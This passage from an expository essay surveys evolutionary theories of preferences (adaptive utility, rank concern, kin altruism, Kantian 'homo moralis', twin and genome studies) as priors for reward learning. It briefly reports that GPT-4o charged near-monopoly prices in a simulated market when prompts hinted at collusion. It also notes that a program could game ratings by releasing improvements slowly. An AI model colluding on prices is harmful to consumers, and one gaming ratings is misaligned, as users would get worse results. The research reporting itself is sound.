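The experimenters recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received the outcomes of three gambles: the two above and one that paid 0.5 or 0.8 millilitres. The larger prize was always 0.15 millilitres above the gamble's average, but the neurons responded about twice as strongly to it in the middle gamble, where the monkeys' utility functions were steepest. The response therefore reflected the utility of the extra juice and not merely its volume. For prizes below the average, the two groups of neurons showed no significant relationship of this kind.

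The result supports a neural measure of utility but is poor evidence that utility adapts. Stauffer and colleagues also measured utility using only amounts between 0 and 0.5 millilitres. If utility had rescaled to this smaller range, a complete S-shape should have appeared. They found only the lower part of the original curve, and concluded that the S-shape did not come from rescaling around the average reward. The monkeys had experienced each gamble more than 10,000 times, so slower adaptation remains possible.

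Other evidence favours relative coding. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) cite a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz as evidence that neurons in the primate orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, represent relative preferences. A learner should therefore estimate how quickly and completely each person's utility adapts, instead of assuming that it always equals a percentile rank.

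### Lasting improvements and steady growth

Many psychologists believe that people return to their usual level of happiness after their lives improve, a pattern called the hedonic treadmill. Robson and Robalino reproduce it in a simulation with nine thresholds. Outcomes are uniformly distributed for the first 20,000 periods. For the next 80,000, they follow the distribution F(x) = x⁵, which makes high outcomes more likely. Average utility rises sharply at the change and then returns to its original level, although the improvement in outcomes is permanent.

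The size of the jump follows from the model. Before the change, an outcome exceeds 4.5 of the nine thresholds on average. Immediately afterwards, with the thresholds still in their old positions, it exceeds 7.8. More than 40% of outcomes land above the highest threshold, where the person cannot tell them apart, so her error rate rises from 5% to about 14%. The temporary happiness and the extra mistakes both occur because the thresholds are too low. Once the thresholds have moved, the average returns to 4.5 and the error rate to 5%.

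If outcomes keep improving, the thresholds never catch up. Outcomes then fall in each interval more often than in the one below it, by an amount that depends on how fast they improve. If the difference is two percentage points, an outcome exceeds 6.15 thresholds on average instead of 4.5, for as long as the improvement lasts. Falling outcomes have the opposite effect.

Robson and Robalino use this result to help explain why wages rise with years of service: workers may like rising wages. The usual explanation, that firms pay for training early and reward experienced workers for staying, does not easily account for rising wages among airline pilots, who often trained in the military, or intercity bus drivers, who have little room to improve. In the model, workers prefer rising wages only if they foresee how their utility will adapt and choose the path with the highest average utility.

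A salary that falls from $60,000 to $40,000 pays more in the early years than one that rises from $40,000 to $60,000. A learner that assumes a fixed utility function and a positive discount rate would therefore have to treat a preference for the rising salary as an error.

### Why satisfaction may fall short of expectations

In a study by Schkade and Kahneman, students in Michigan and Los Angeles reported similar satisfaction with their lives, but the Michigan students expected people in Los Angeles to be happier. Schkade and Kahneman called this a focusing illusion. In their view, someone who moves to California for the weather may be making a mistake, because her decision utility exceeds her experienced utility.

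Robson and Samuelson argue that both utilities may be working as they should. Their model has two periods. For example, a person first decides whether to move and later decides how to live in the new place. As in Rayo and Becker's model, utility has fixed bounds and people can't perceive small differences in it, so it helps to adjust the benchmark after the first outcome. The original benchmark is best for choosing where to live, and the adjusted one for choosing what to do there.

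They then ask what would happen if people foresaw the adjustment. In some cases, every first choice would lead to the same expected satisfaction, one half on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who knew this would have no reason to choose well. People have a reason in these cases because they mistakenly believe that a good choice will make them happier.

In another of their examples, a person chooses an amount of effort x between 0 and 1. The effort reduces her fitness by x² in the first period, and brings a benefit of 2x in the second if she uses it well. Suppose the first-period loss also carries over in full to the second period. Her total gain is then

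2x − 2x²

The best choice is x = ½, for a fitness gain of ½. Someone who foresees that her benchmark will adjust to her worse condition ignores the loss and considers only the later benefit. She chooses x = 1, which makes her appear extremely patient, but she gains no more fitness than if she had made no effort.

Selection could also have avoided this problem by tying the benchmark to a person's opportunities instead of her past results. Rayo and Becker point out that she then couldn't make herself happier later by doing badly now. She could foresee the adjustment without harm, but her benchmark would have to separate the effects of luck from those of her own choices.

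The argument also counts a choice as correct if it maximizes fitness. A woman who moves to California to be happier, and is no happier there, has made a mistake by her own standard even if the move was good for her fitness. Robson and Samuelson accept that people have no duty to maximize fitness, but add that this does not make experienced utility the right standard.

### Learning from satisfaction ratings

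If experienced utility adapts, satisfaction ratings are unreliable evidence of the lasting value of what people receive. Suppose the person in the earlier example rates each outcome by its percentile rank among recent ones. She gives an outcome of 0.8 a rating of 0.8 before conditions improve and 0.33 after she has adapted. A learner that treated ratings as rewards would assign the same outcome a much lower reward after she adapted. If it compared her average rating before the improvement with her average long afterwards, it would estimate the value of the improvement as zero.

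The learner can correct for this if it has a record of what she has recently experienced. After the improvement, a rating of 0.33 corresponds to an outcome of 0.33^(1/5), or about 0.8. In practice, the learner would also have to estimate how quickly she adapts and which experiences she compares outcomes with. Asking her to compare two outcomes at the same moment avoids part of the problem, because she prefers 0.9 to 0.8 both before and after she adapts. But how often she chooses 0.9 still changes as she adapts, so that frequency isn't a fixed measure of how much better 0.9 is.

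Ratings also create a poor incentive. A program that maximized average ratings could earn higher ratings by releasing improvements slowly than all at once, since steady growth keeps outcomes ahead of the benchmark. The user would have worse results in the meantime.

Reported pleasure may not follow the utility that drives choices, so a learner should not assume that ratings adapt in exactly this way. A user's rating of an outcome may fall because she enjoys it less, or because she now reserves high marks for something better. Her choices could help distinguish these explanations only if the feelings behind her ratings also affect what she chooses.

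## Status, altruism and moral preferences

In Rayo and Becker's model of happiness, a forager compares her harvest with her neighbours' because theirs help her judge whether hers came from a good choice or luck. Evolutionary theory offers at least two other reasons why people care about their relative standing, and it also explains why they might care how others fare. A reward learner that scores only a person's own outcomes leaves out both concerns.

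### Information, scale and rank

Other people's consumption shows what is attainable. *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects* (Samuelson, 2004) models an environment in which selection makes people care about others' consumption, to make up for what they don't know about their surroundings. Suppose a forager thinks a rich season and a poor one equally likely. A search for food succeeds 80% of the time in a rich season and 20% in a poor one, and is worth the effort only if her chance of success is above 60%. Her chance is 50%, so she should stay at home. If she sees a neighbour return with food, a rich season becomes 80% likely and her chance of success rises to 68%, so she should go. She doesn't need to calculate any of this if hunger feels worse next to someone who has eaten. Readers of the formal model need the correction that Nöldeke and Samuelson (2005) published under the same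 title.

A person can also judge her own consumption against other people's, as Rayo and Becker's forager does. This comparison affects how satisfied she is with an outcome, but not necessarily which option she should choose.

Rank may also matter for its own sake. *Evolution of envy* (2015) points out that desirable mates and coveted jobs are scarce, so whoever gets one gets it at a rival's expense. Collins's *An evolutionary explanation of consumption* summarizes a model by De Fraja in which men divide their resources between conspicuous consumption and staying alive. Women can see only the consumption. Men of higher quality have more to spend on both, so conspicuous consumption can signal quality.

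These explanations predict different choices. Suppose a woman can take a job that pays $50,000 while her colleagues earn $40,000, or one that pays $55,000 while they earn $70,000. If she uses colleagues' pay only as information, it stops mattering once she knows what each job pays and what she could earn elsewhere, so she takes the $55,000 job. If their pay only sets the scale on which she judges her own, she also takes the $55,000 job, unless she foresees that she will be less satisfied with it. If she cares about rank, she may take the $50,000 job, and more information about wages won't change her mind. But if rank doesn't affect promotion and nobody outside the office can find out who earns what, a higher rank no longer benefits her, and she should take the $55,000 job.

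However, evolved tastes can outlast their causes. If selection built discomfort at others' success directly into preferences, as in Samuelson's model, the discomfort may persist even in someone who knows every wage in the industry. So if the effect disappears once people have the information, that supports the first explanation, but if it remains, that doesn't rule the explanation out.

The explanations imply different ways for a reward learner to model the effect of colleagues' pay. If their pay gives a person information, it belongs in the model of her beliefs, and if it sets the scale she uses to rate outcomes, it belongs in the model of how she rates them. Only a concern with rank needs its own weight in the reward function. De Fraja's model suggests a prior in which the weight on rank is positive for goods that other people can see, such as cars, and near zero for goods they can't, such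 as pension savings.

### Why cautious people buy lottery tickets

Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. The economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage explained this with a utility curve that flattens as wealth rises, then bends upwards, then flattens again, but they gave no independent reason for the shape. *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk* (Robson, 1992) derives this shape from a concern with rank.

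An example shows how this works. Let w be a person's wealth in thousands of dollars and F(w) the share of people who have less. Wealth runs from 0 to 200, and people become steadily more numerous up to 100 and steadily rarer after that. Suppose utility is

U(w) = ln w + 16 × F(w)

The logarithm makes people cautious about risk. But up to $100,000, each additional thousand dollars moves a person ahead of more people than the previous thousand did. Between $25,000 and $100,000, this effect outweighs the logarithm's, and the curve bends upwards.

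A woman with 20,000 dollars then refuses an even chance of winning or losing 10,000. But she will pay 10 dollars for a 1 in 15,000 chance of winning 100,000, although the ticket returns only 6.67 dollars on average. A win would move her from near the bottom of the distribution into the top third.

Suppose everyone's wealth doubles. If the curve depended only on absolute wealth, as in Friedman and Savage's account, she would move into the part that bends upwards and would accept an even chance of winning or losing 20,000 dollars. If she cares about rank, she still refuses that bet. She also keeps buying lottery tickets, but wants bigger prizes. She no longer pays 10 dollars for a 1 in 15,000 chance at 100,000 dollars, but she pays 20 dollars for the same chance at 200,000 dollars.

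If the curve stayed fixed, people on its upward-bending part would accept fair gambles until nobody was left there. In Robson's model, a middle class can survive because the curve depends on how wealth is distributed. Gambling also harms bystanders in this model, because every winner lowers the rank of the people she overtakes. The average rank stays at one half, so gamblers as a group take on risk without gaining rank. The resulting distribution of wealth can be inefficient, meaning that another distribution would make some people better off and nobody worse off.

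The extra attention to rare events described in the previous section can also explain why people buy lottery tickets. Even-odds gambles help to tell the two explanations apart. In the example, someone with 60,000 dollars accepts an even chance of winning or losing 30,000 because she is on the part of the curve that bends upwards. Extra attention to rare events would not lead her to accept, since neither outcome is rare. The evidence for the rank explanation is not encouraging. Later models of this kind predict more gambling in more equal societies, but Falk and colleagues found in 2015 that people take more risks in countries with more inequality. A prior should therefore allow for this curve without assuming that most users have it.

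### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people in a country tend to be happier than poorer ones, but that average happiness did not seem to rise as the country grew richer. Robson and Robalino derive this paradox from adaptive utility, because people get used to their country's new wealth. Another possible explanation is that people care about their rank, since growth cannot raise the average rank.

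In the lottery example, a person gains 9.3 units of utility if only her own wealth rises from 20,000 to 100,000 dollars. If everyone's wealth grows fivefold, she gains 1.6, about a sixth as much.

Economists still dispute the Easterlin paradox. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that people in richer countries are more satisfied, that satisfaction tends to rise with economic growth, and that earlier work had overstated the role of relative income. Easterlin and his co-authors reply that happiness and income rise and fall together in booms and recessions, so only long-term trends are relevant, and that these show no lasting gain in happiness. The results depend partly on which countries and years a study includes.

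A weak upward trend would not refute a concern with rank, because it would fit the example above. A flat trend would not establish that people care about rank, because adaptation also predicts a flat trend. The two explanations differ more clearly on how the speed of growth affects happiness. If people adapt with a delay, those in a fast-growing country should be happier than those in a stagnant one with the same income. If people care only about rank, growth that leaves everyone's rank unchanged should make no difference.

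### Helping relatives

People also give up things of their own to benefit others. Hamilton's rule, which the biologist Bill Hamilton published in 1964, states when selection favours this. As Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) explain in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, altruism evolves if

r × b > c

Here b is the fitness the recipient gains, c is the fitness the helper loses, and r is their genetic relatedness.

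Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, works this out for pairs of siblings. Each child inherits the behaviour of one parent, picked at random, and a share p of parents are helpers. Half the time, a helper's sibling inherited from the same parent and is also a helper. Otherwise, the sibling is a helper with probability p. A helper has a helpful sibling with probability ½ + ½p, and a non-helper has one with probability ½p. The difference is ½ however common helpers are, so helping spreads if half the benefit exceeds the cost. If the benefit b is 3 and the cost c is 1, selection favours helping a full sibling but not a half-sibling, for whom relatedness r is ¼.

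A learner could use Hamilton's rule as a prior by adding relatives' outcomes to a user's reward function, with weights centred on ½ for a sister and ⅛ for a cousin. The rule applies to fitness, though, and 1,000 dollars may do far more for a sister who is short of rent than for a rich brother. The prior is therefore more reliable for ranking relatives by closeness than for setting weights on money.

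The rule does not explain kindness to strangers. Samuelson suggests that people may not know who their relatives are and may treat anyone who behaves like family as family. This would make altruism more common in family-like circumstances, but Samuelson calls the prediction vague and the evidence for it anecdotal.

### Acting as if everyone did the same

The difference of ½ between siblings is an example of the index of assortativity, which measures how much likelier people of a given type are to meet their own type than others are to meet that type. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, use this index to derive a utility function for people who can't see one another's preferences. Write π(x, y) for a person's payoff when she plays x and her partner plays y. The utility function is

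U(x, y) = (1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x)

The first part is her own payoff, and the second is the payoff she would get if her partner acted as she does. The second part resembles Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. At k = 0 she is purely selfish, and at k = 1 she considers only what would be best if everyone acted as she does. Alger and Weibull call people with such preferences *homo moralis* and find that selection favours a k equal to the index of assortativity.

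To see why, suppose a rare mutant plays y in a population that plays x. If the index is σ, the mutant meets its own kind with probability σ and everyone else with probability 1 − σ, so it earns

(1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y)

This is the same utility function with k = σ. If everyone else plays the strategy that maximizes it, no mutant can earn more.

The prisoner's dilemma shows what k does. Two players each earn 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator 2. If a player cooperates with probability x and her partner with probability y, she earns on average

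π(x, y) = 3 − x + 4y − xy

If both cooperate with probability x, each earns 3 + 3x − x².

With k = 0, she never cooperates, because a higher x always lowers π(x, y). Two such players earn 3 each. With k = 1, she maximizes 3 + 3x − x², which rises all the way to x = 1, so she always cooperates. Two such players earn 5 each.

With k = ½, she weighs the two parts equally. A small increase in x lowers her own payoff at a rate of 1 + y and raises the payoff from shared behaviour at a rate of 3 − 2x. If both players are alike, y = x, and the rates balance when 1 + x = 3 − 2x. Each player then cooperates two-thirds of the time (x = ⅔) and earns 4.56 on average. In this game, players start to cooperate once k exceeds ¼ and always cooperate once k reaches ⅔.

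The working paper *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) calculates the index for several kinds of relationship. It is ½ for full siblings, ¼ for half-siblings, and 0.3 for business partners if they learn their values at school and 30% of them team up with a former schoolmate. The same person can therefore be highly moral with her family and quite selfish in an anonymous market. This supports a prior with a separate k for each kind of relationship, each between 0 and 1 and higher where people mostly deal with others who share their upbringing.

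A reward function defined only over outcomes cannot represent these preferences. When k is above zero, utility depends on a person's probability of cooperating as well as on the outcome, which violates the usual axioms of expected utility. The player with k = ½ strictly prefers cooperating two-thirds of the time to either pure strategy. An ordinary Boltzmann learner would model the player's defections in the remaining third as random error.

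### Morality or altruism

An altruist instead adds her partner's payoff, multiplied by some weight, to her own. With a weight of ½, two altruists in this prisoner's dilemma can also settle on each cooperating two-thirds of the time. But an altruist who is sure that her partner will cooperate defects, because 7 + ½ × 2 = 8 is more than 5 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. A moral player with k = ½ who is sure of the same thing cooperates half the time. Both types cooperate when they are sure that their partner will defect.

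Akdeniz and colleagues dispute that selection favours moral players over altruists wherever the two behave differently, as Alger and Weibull's result seems to imply. They found that, under the original definition of stability, a moral type can count as stable merely because the game has no equilibrium, and so no mutant payoff to compare with its own. To close this loophole, they try two ways of letting players mix their strategies. Under one, moral players and altruists sometimes behave differently, but altruists then win in direct competition. Under the other, nobody can displace the moral players, but every equilibrium between moral players is also an equilibrium between altruists.

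The theory therefore supports the claim that people have some concern for others, with a strength set by assortativity, more strongly than the claim that this concern is Kantian. A learner should include both the Kantian and non-Kantian forms in its prior, then distinguish them using choices people make when they already know their partner's move.

### Whether others can see what a person wants

If people meet at random and can't observe one another's preferences, selfishness has the advantage. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that in a stable population everyone then does as well for herself as she can, given how others behave. Samuelson explains that people with different preferences face the same partners, who treat them all alike, so those who act most nearly as if they wanted only their own payoff earn the most.

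Visible preferences can change how others behave. Suppose one person proposes how to divide 10 dollars and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. If proposers know that a woman refuses anything below 4 dollars, they will offer her 4. If they can't tell her from anyone else and offer 1, she refuses and gets nothing, while a selfish person accepts and gets 1. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that in almost every game, a player can benefit from having preferences that differ in some way from their actual payoff.

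But a person who only looks as if she would refuse does better still, because she gets the offer of 4 and also accepts a 1 when it comes. Samuelson therefore considers visible preferences a weak foundation unless a model explains why such mimics don't spread. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* suggests a possible answer. In its models, more elaborate strategies can undermine concern for others, but they take resources to learn and carry out, which could protect simpler preferences.

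Which outcomes are stable also depends on how well people can read each other's preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that a signal that fully reveals a partner's preferences can upset some otherwise stable outcomes, even if people rarely receive it. Pardo (2017) shows in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that an almost uninformative signal does not have this effect, however often people receive it.

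These results support a prior that puts much of its probability on a person having no concern for strangers whom she meets at random and whose motives she cannot discern. Generosity and a readiness to punish both become more plausible when she is dealing with lasting partners who know her well.

Refusing a low offer may not express a preference. Samuelson proposes that because reasoning takes effort, people use the same rule for several kinds of game, including some it doesn't suit. If people refused because they disliked inequality, they should also refuse similarly unequal results in a game where only the larger of two contributions to a shared good counts, but experiments suggest that they don't. On this account, the learner should explain the refusal in its model of how people choose, not in the reward function it infers.

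### Estimates in people

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, measured these preferences in a laboratory. Their 112 participants played trust games, bargaining games and versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. They fitted a utility function that combines k with a dislike of being behind and a dislike of being ahead, and used a version of the Boltzmann model to convert it into choices.

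For the participants as a whole, k was 0.10. They disliked being behind by one point as much as losing 0.16 points of their own, and being ahead by one point as much as losing 0.24. Van Leeuwen and Alger found that two or three types describe the participants well. Every type has some Kantian concern, but the types differ in whether they dislike being ahead, being behind or both. A learner could use a prior with a separate peak for each type.

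The dislike of being ahead is the opposite of what a taste for high rank would produce. But rank brought these participants neither mates nor jobs, so the result is little evidence of how people value rank when it does bring such rewards. The value of k is also hard to compare with the theory, because the index of assortativity is zero if partners in a laboratory meet at random. A k of 0.10 could reflect habits from outside the laboratory, and Alger and Weibull expect many people to become more selfish over a long session.

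### Training language models on moral preferences

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) gave the same games to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as first mover in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 30% for people, and changing the payoffs made little difference. Its estimated parameters were only 0.05 for k but 0.61 for dislike of being ahead. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same game.

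Lu and colleagues then trained two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples. They calculated the best strategy in the prisoner's dilemma for a purely selfish player and for one with k = ½, and trained one version on the reasoning and answers for each player. Describing the same preferences only in a prompt had not produced stable behaviour that responded to payoffs.

The training affected choices outside these games. In a simulated market with two sellers, prompts that hinted at collusion led the original GPT-4o to charge nearly the monopoly price. The selfish version charged less, and the moral version charged the least. When the prompts emphasized competition, the selfish version charged the competitive price and the moral version went below it. The selfish version was also less willing to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people if family members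 would ride in it, while the moral version's answer did not change.

Other work estimates the preferences that language models already have. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) fits a utility function to models' answers to moral questions, with an ideal answer to each question and a weight for how much the question matters. Seven models answered consistently enough to pass a test for near-rational choice, and they differed moderately in both ideals and weights. Lu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Cook and colleagues, who estimated language models' inequality aversion and discounting and found that both depended on the framing of the questions.

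The trained versions of GPT-4o are also a useful test for reward learning, because Lu and colleagues knew which utility function had generated the training examples. When they estimated k from the trained models' choices, they got 0.41 instead of 0.5 for the moral version and 0.17 instead of 0 for the selfish one. Imperfect training may explain part of these gaps, since the selfish version, for example, always cooperated as first mover, even when its stated beliefs made that a poor choice.

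Another possible cause is the utility function itself. If a player expects her partner to behave as she does, π(x, y) and π(x, x) are equal, and a learner can infer almost nothing about k from her choices. The human participants also expected others to behave roughly as they did, so the estimate of 0.10 for them may have the same weakness. A learner would get better evidence by telling the player beforehand that her partner will act differently from her.

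## Evidence that preferences are inherited and shared

Evolutionary models predict which preferences selection would have favoured in human ancestors. These predictions apply to living people only if three premises hold. The preferences must pass from parents to children or develop reliably in almost everyone, ancestral conditions must have resembled those in the model, and people must still respond in the same way now that they live with wages, banks and supermarkets.

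### What twins reveal about risk and time

Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a population that goes with their genetic differences. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, then

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

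For example, if risk aversion has a correlation of 0.40 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins, its heritability is 30%. Shared upbringing accounts for another 10% of the variation, and the remaining 60% comes from individual experience and measurement error.

Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023), in *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*, paid 560 pairs of adult Australian twins according to their choices among gambles and delayed payments. Genes accounted for 36 to 48% of the variation in risk aversion. The paper's pooled estimate from earlier twin studies is lower, at 25%, with a confidence interval of 20 to 30%. Measurement error could explain most of this gap. The paper cites an estimate that noise makes up about 40% of the variation in experimental measures of risk aversion, and excluding that noise would raise the pooled estimate from 25% to about 42%.

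Kettlewell and colleagues' preferred model showed no genetic influence on time preference, and shared upbringing accounted for 33% of the variation. Earlier studies had put the genetic share at 38%, with an interval of 16 to 59%. The results differ partly because Kettlewell and colleagues allowed for the curvature of utility. If the value of money rises with its square root, 60 dollars is worth only 9.5% more than 50, so someone who takes the 50 today may not be very impatient. When they left this correction out, the estimated influence shifted from upbringing to genes. Earlier studies may therefore have mistaken heritable attitudes to risk for heritable impatience. But only 159 of the twin pairs were fraternal, so the estimate of zero genetic influence is uncertain.

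Twins can also become alike by influencing each other. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, studied the earnings of American twins. When they excluded pairs who worked at the same firm, the part of earnings that depends on the employer was substantially less heritable. The Australian data show less sign of this problem, since twins who had lived together longer did not have noticeably more similar preferences.

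### Searching the genome

Genome-wide association studies test whether people who carry particular DNA variants differ in a trait. Karlsson Linnér and colleagues (2019), in *Genome-wide association analyses of risk tolerance and risky behaviors*, compared almost 940,000 people of European ancestry who had answered a question about taking risks. They linked 99 regions of the genome to the answers, but each variant explained less than 0.02% of the variation. All the common variants together explained about 5%, compared with the roughly 30% attributed to genes in twin studies. A score that adds up the effects of a person's variants predicted 1.6% of the variation in a separate sample.

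Studies of common genetic variants miss rare ones, and one survey question is a noisy measure. Common variants explained about 16% of the variation in an index of speeding, drinking, smoking and number of sexual partners.

The results for discounting are similar. *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* (Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues, 2025) used a 27-item questionnaire about sooner and later payments, answered by 134,935 customers of the testing company 23andMe. Common genetic variants explained about 10% of the variation in discounting, and an association that the same group had reported earlier from a smaller sample did not replicate. *Genome‐Wide Association Studies of Delay Discounting and Impulsive Personality Traits in Children* (Deng, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) estimated a heritability of 20% among 5,548 children aged nine and ten, but with a margin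 of error from about zero to 40%.

Genetic variants associated with steeper discounting also tend to be associated with less education (genetic correlation −0.57). After Thorpe and colleagues removed the genetic influences that discounting shares with education, intelligence and executive function, no region of the genome remained significantly associated with discounting. The questionnaire may therefore partly measure how well people work out what a delayed sum is worth, which Robson and Robalino suspect is also true of laboratory discount rates.

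A German study, *Genes, Cognitive Skills, and Preferences* (Graeber, Maneein and Schröder, 2026), complicates this reading. It used saliva samples from a household panel to calculate a genetic index of cognitive skill. The index had no consistent relationship with patience. People with a higher index were slightly more averse to risk, although people who do well on cognitive tests tend to be less averse.

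### Why heritable traits need not be adaptations

Karlsson Linnér and colleagues also tested genes that smaller studies had linked to risk-taking, including dopamine-related genes, and found no evidence that these matter more than others. Dopamine neurons may still carry the utility signal that Stauffer and colleagues recorded in monkeys, because studies of differences between people cannot detect a mechanism that works the same way in everyone.

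The number of fingers has a low heritability even though genes build five on each hand, because many people who have fewer lost them in accidents. Strong selection tends to reduce heritable variation because the less successful variants disappear. The variation that remains may come from new mutations, from selection that keeps changing direction, or from variants that hardly affect fitness. A heritability of 40% for risk aversion is compatible with any of these explanations.

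Heritability also changes with circumstances. If genes contribute one unit of variance to a trait and people's surroundings contribute three, heritability is 25%. If surroundings then become more equal and contribute only one unit, heritability rises to 50%, though nobody's genes have changed.

Even inconsistent choices can be heritable. In *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, Shikishima, Hiraishi and colleagues (2015) gave 1,199 Japanese adult twins the Allais problem, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people contradict expected utility theory. Genes accounted for about a third of the variation in responses. A reward learner cannot use this figure to decide whether the contradictory choices are mistakes or reflect real preferences, since genes can influence either.

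Heritability determines how quickly a trait can respond to selection. In a simple model, the population average shifts each generation by the heritability times the difference between the parents' average and the population's. If heritability is 25% and parents in each generation are on average a tenth of a standard deviation more patient than the population, patience rises by half a standard deviation in 20 generations, or about 500 years.

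To show that a preference is an adaptation, researchers need evidence about how it works. They can test whether it changes with the circumstances the theory identifies, and whether it appears in distant societies and related species.

### Ancestral conditions and mismatch

Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, points out that we are deeply uncertain about the environment in which humans evolved and about which traits were under selection. This uncertainty affects some derivations more than others. The argument for inborn tastes requires little more than that people had few children and that certain foods were reliably good for them. Hamilton's rule requires that relatives could help one another. Nearly all human ancestors met these conditions. But the catastrophe model of discounting depends on how often disasters struck, and the models of shared risk depend on which ages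 suffered most. Our ignorance of the past therefore weakens predictions of magnitude more than predictions of broad tendencies, such as a taste for sugar or concern for kin.

A theory may correctly explain why a preference evolved without describing how it works today. Biologists use the term "mismatch" when an evolved response no longer has the effect on fitness that made it spread. The craving for pastry is one example. Doubt about rewards promised far in the future may be another, if it persists even when a government guarantees a bank deposit.

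Experiments with monkeys and foragers can test whether a particular bias develops only under modern institutions.

### Capuchin traders and Hadza foragers

Laurie Santos and collaborators taught capuchin monkeys to exchange tokens for food. The monkeys bought more of a food when its price fell, as human shoppers do. In an experiment that the Russell Sage Foundation describes, one researcher showed a monkey two pieces of apple but handed over only one. A second researcher showed one piece and handed it over. The monkeys received the same amount from both, but according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkey Business*, they traded with the second researcher 79% of the time. Santos and collaborators concluded that the monkeys judged food against a reference point and disliked losses. They suggested that these biases may be innate, since the ancestors of capuchins and humans separated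 more than 30 million years ago.

Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) ran three experiments with monkeys and humans and proposed a simpler explanation than loss aversion. A researcher who shows two pieces of food has to take one away before handing over the other, so the food arrives slightly later. A monkey that dislikes waiting would avoid that researcher even if it had no aversion to losses.

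*Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys* (Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos, 2008) examines the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. Monkeys that held one food were reluctant to exchange it for another they had liked about as much. The researchers ran four experiments to rule out other explanations.

Evidence from people, by contrast, suggests that attachment to possessions varies with exposure to markets. In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, Coren Apicella and colleagues (2014) randomly gave Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania one of two similar goods, such as packets of biscuits or lighters, and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership makes no difference, about half should swap. About half did in isolated camps, but only about a quarter did in camps close to a village with markets and tourists.

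In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a swap rate of one quarter corresponds to an extra value of 1.1 for the good in hand, if the two goods are otherwise equally attractive. For the isolated camps, the extra value is zero. The camps were not randomly assigned to their locations, so people who already felt more attached to possessions may have moved closer to the markets. But the result is hard to reconcile with an endowment effect that develops in everyone.

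The Hadza findings need not contradict the monkey experiments, because the capuchins were experienced traders, more like the Hadza near the village than those in the isolated camps. Selection may have produced a capacity for the endowment effect that develops only under certain conditions. If so, a learner's prior should predict the effect among people who buy and sell regularly, and allow for its absence in others.

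### Differences between populations

Armin Falk and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries for *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018). Average preferences differed a good deal between countries, but people within a country differed much more. A person's country accounted for about 14% of the variation in patience and 9% of the variation in willingness to take risks.

Some of the differences in preferences between countries correlate with ancient migrations. Becker, Enke and Falk (2020), in *Ancient Origins of the Global Variation in Economic Preferences*, used genetic and linguistic distances to estimate how long ago the ancestors of different populations separated. The longer ago two populations separated, the more their preferences tend to differ today, especially about risk and the treatment of others. This does not establish a genetic cause, because separated populations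 also develop different languages, institutions and ways of raising children.

*The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* (Galor and Özak, 2016) connects patience with farming. A farmer gives up food and labour at planting time for a harvest months later. Where the climate allowed higher yields, farmers gained more from this sacrifice, so patient families could prosper and others could learn from them. Galor and Özak found that people whose ancestors came from such places are more oriented towards the long term. The same holds for children of immigrants, who grew up in a different country from the one where their ancestors farmed.

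Galor and Özak addressed the possibility that patient people had simply settled on better land. They used the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1500, which changed potential yields in places where people already lived, and found that those changes also predict patience today. The calculation with 20 generations shows that 500 years is long enough for genetic change, but it assumed a heritability of 25%. If Kettlewell and colleagues are right that upbringing matters and genes do not, the change in patience must have spread through families and communities instead.

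Current circumstances matter too. Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested more than 13,000 people in 61 countries and found familiar patterns of discounting around the world, but people preferred sooner, smaller payments more often where inequality and inflation were high. High inflation gives even someone with no pure time preference a good reason to take money early.

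*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated the original questions behind prospect theory with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, though some effects were weaker than in the original. This is good evidence that a model of choice can use the same general form in many countries. It is weaker evidence that this form is inborn, because people in all 19 countries grow up with money and markets. Among the Hadza, for example, people living near the village showed the endowment effect but people in isolated camps did not, so studying only the first group would have made the effect seem universal.

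The Hadza results, the immigrant and crop evidence, and the effect of inflation suggest that preferences come from culture or adjust to circumstances rather than being fixed. The evidence of genetic influence is strongest for risk aversion, but it concerns differences among individuals, mostly of European ancestry.

### Whether the genome can specify values

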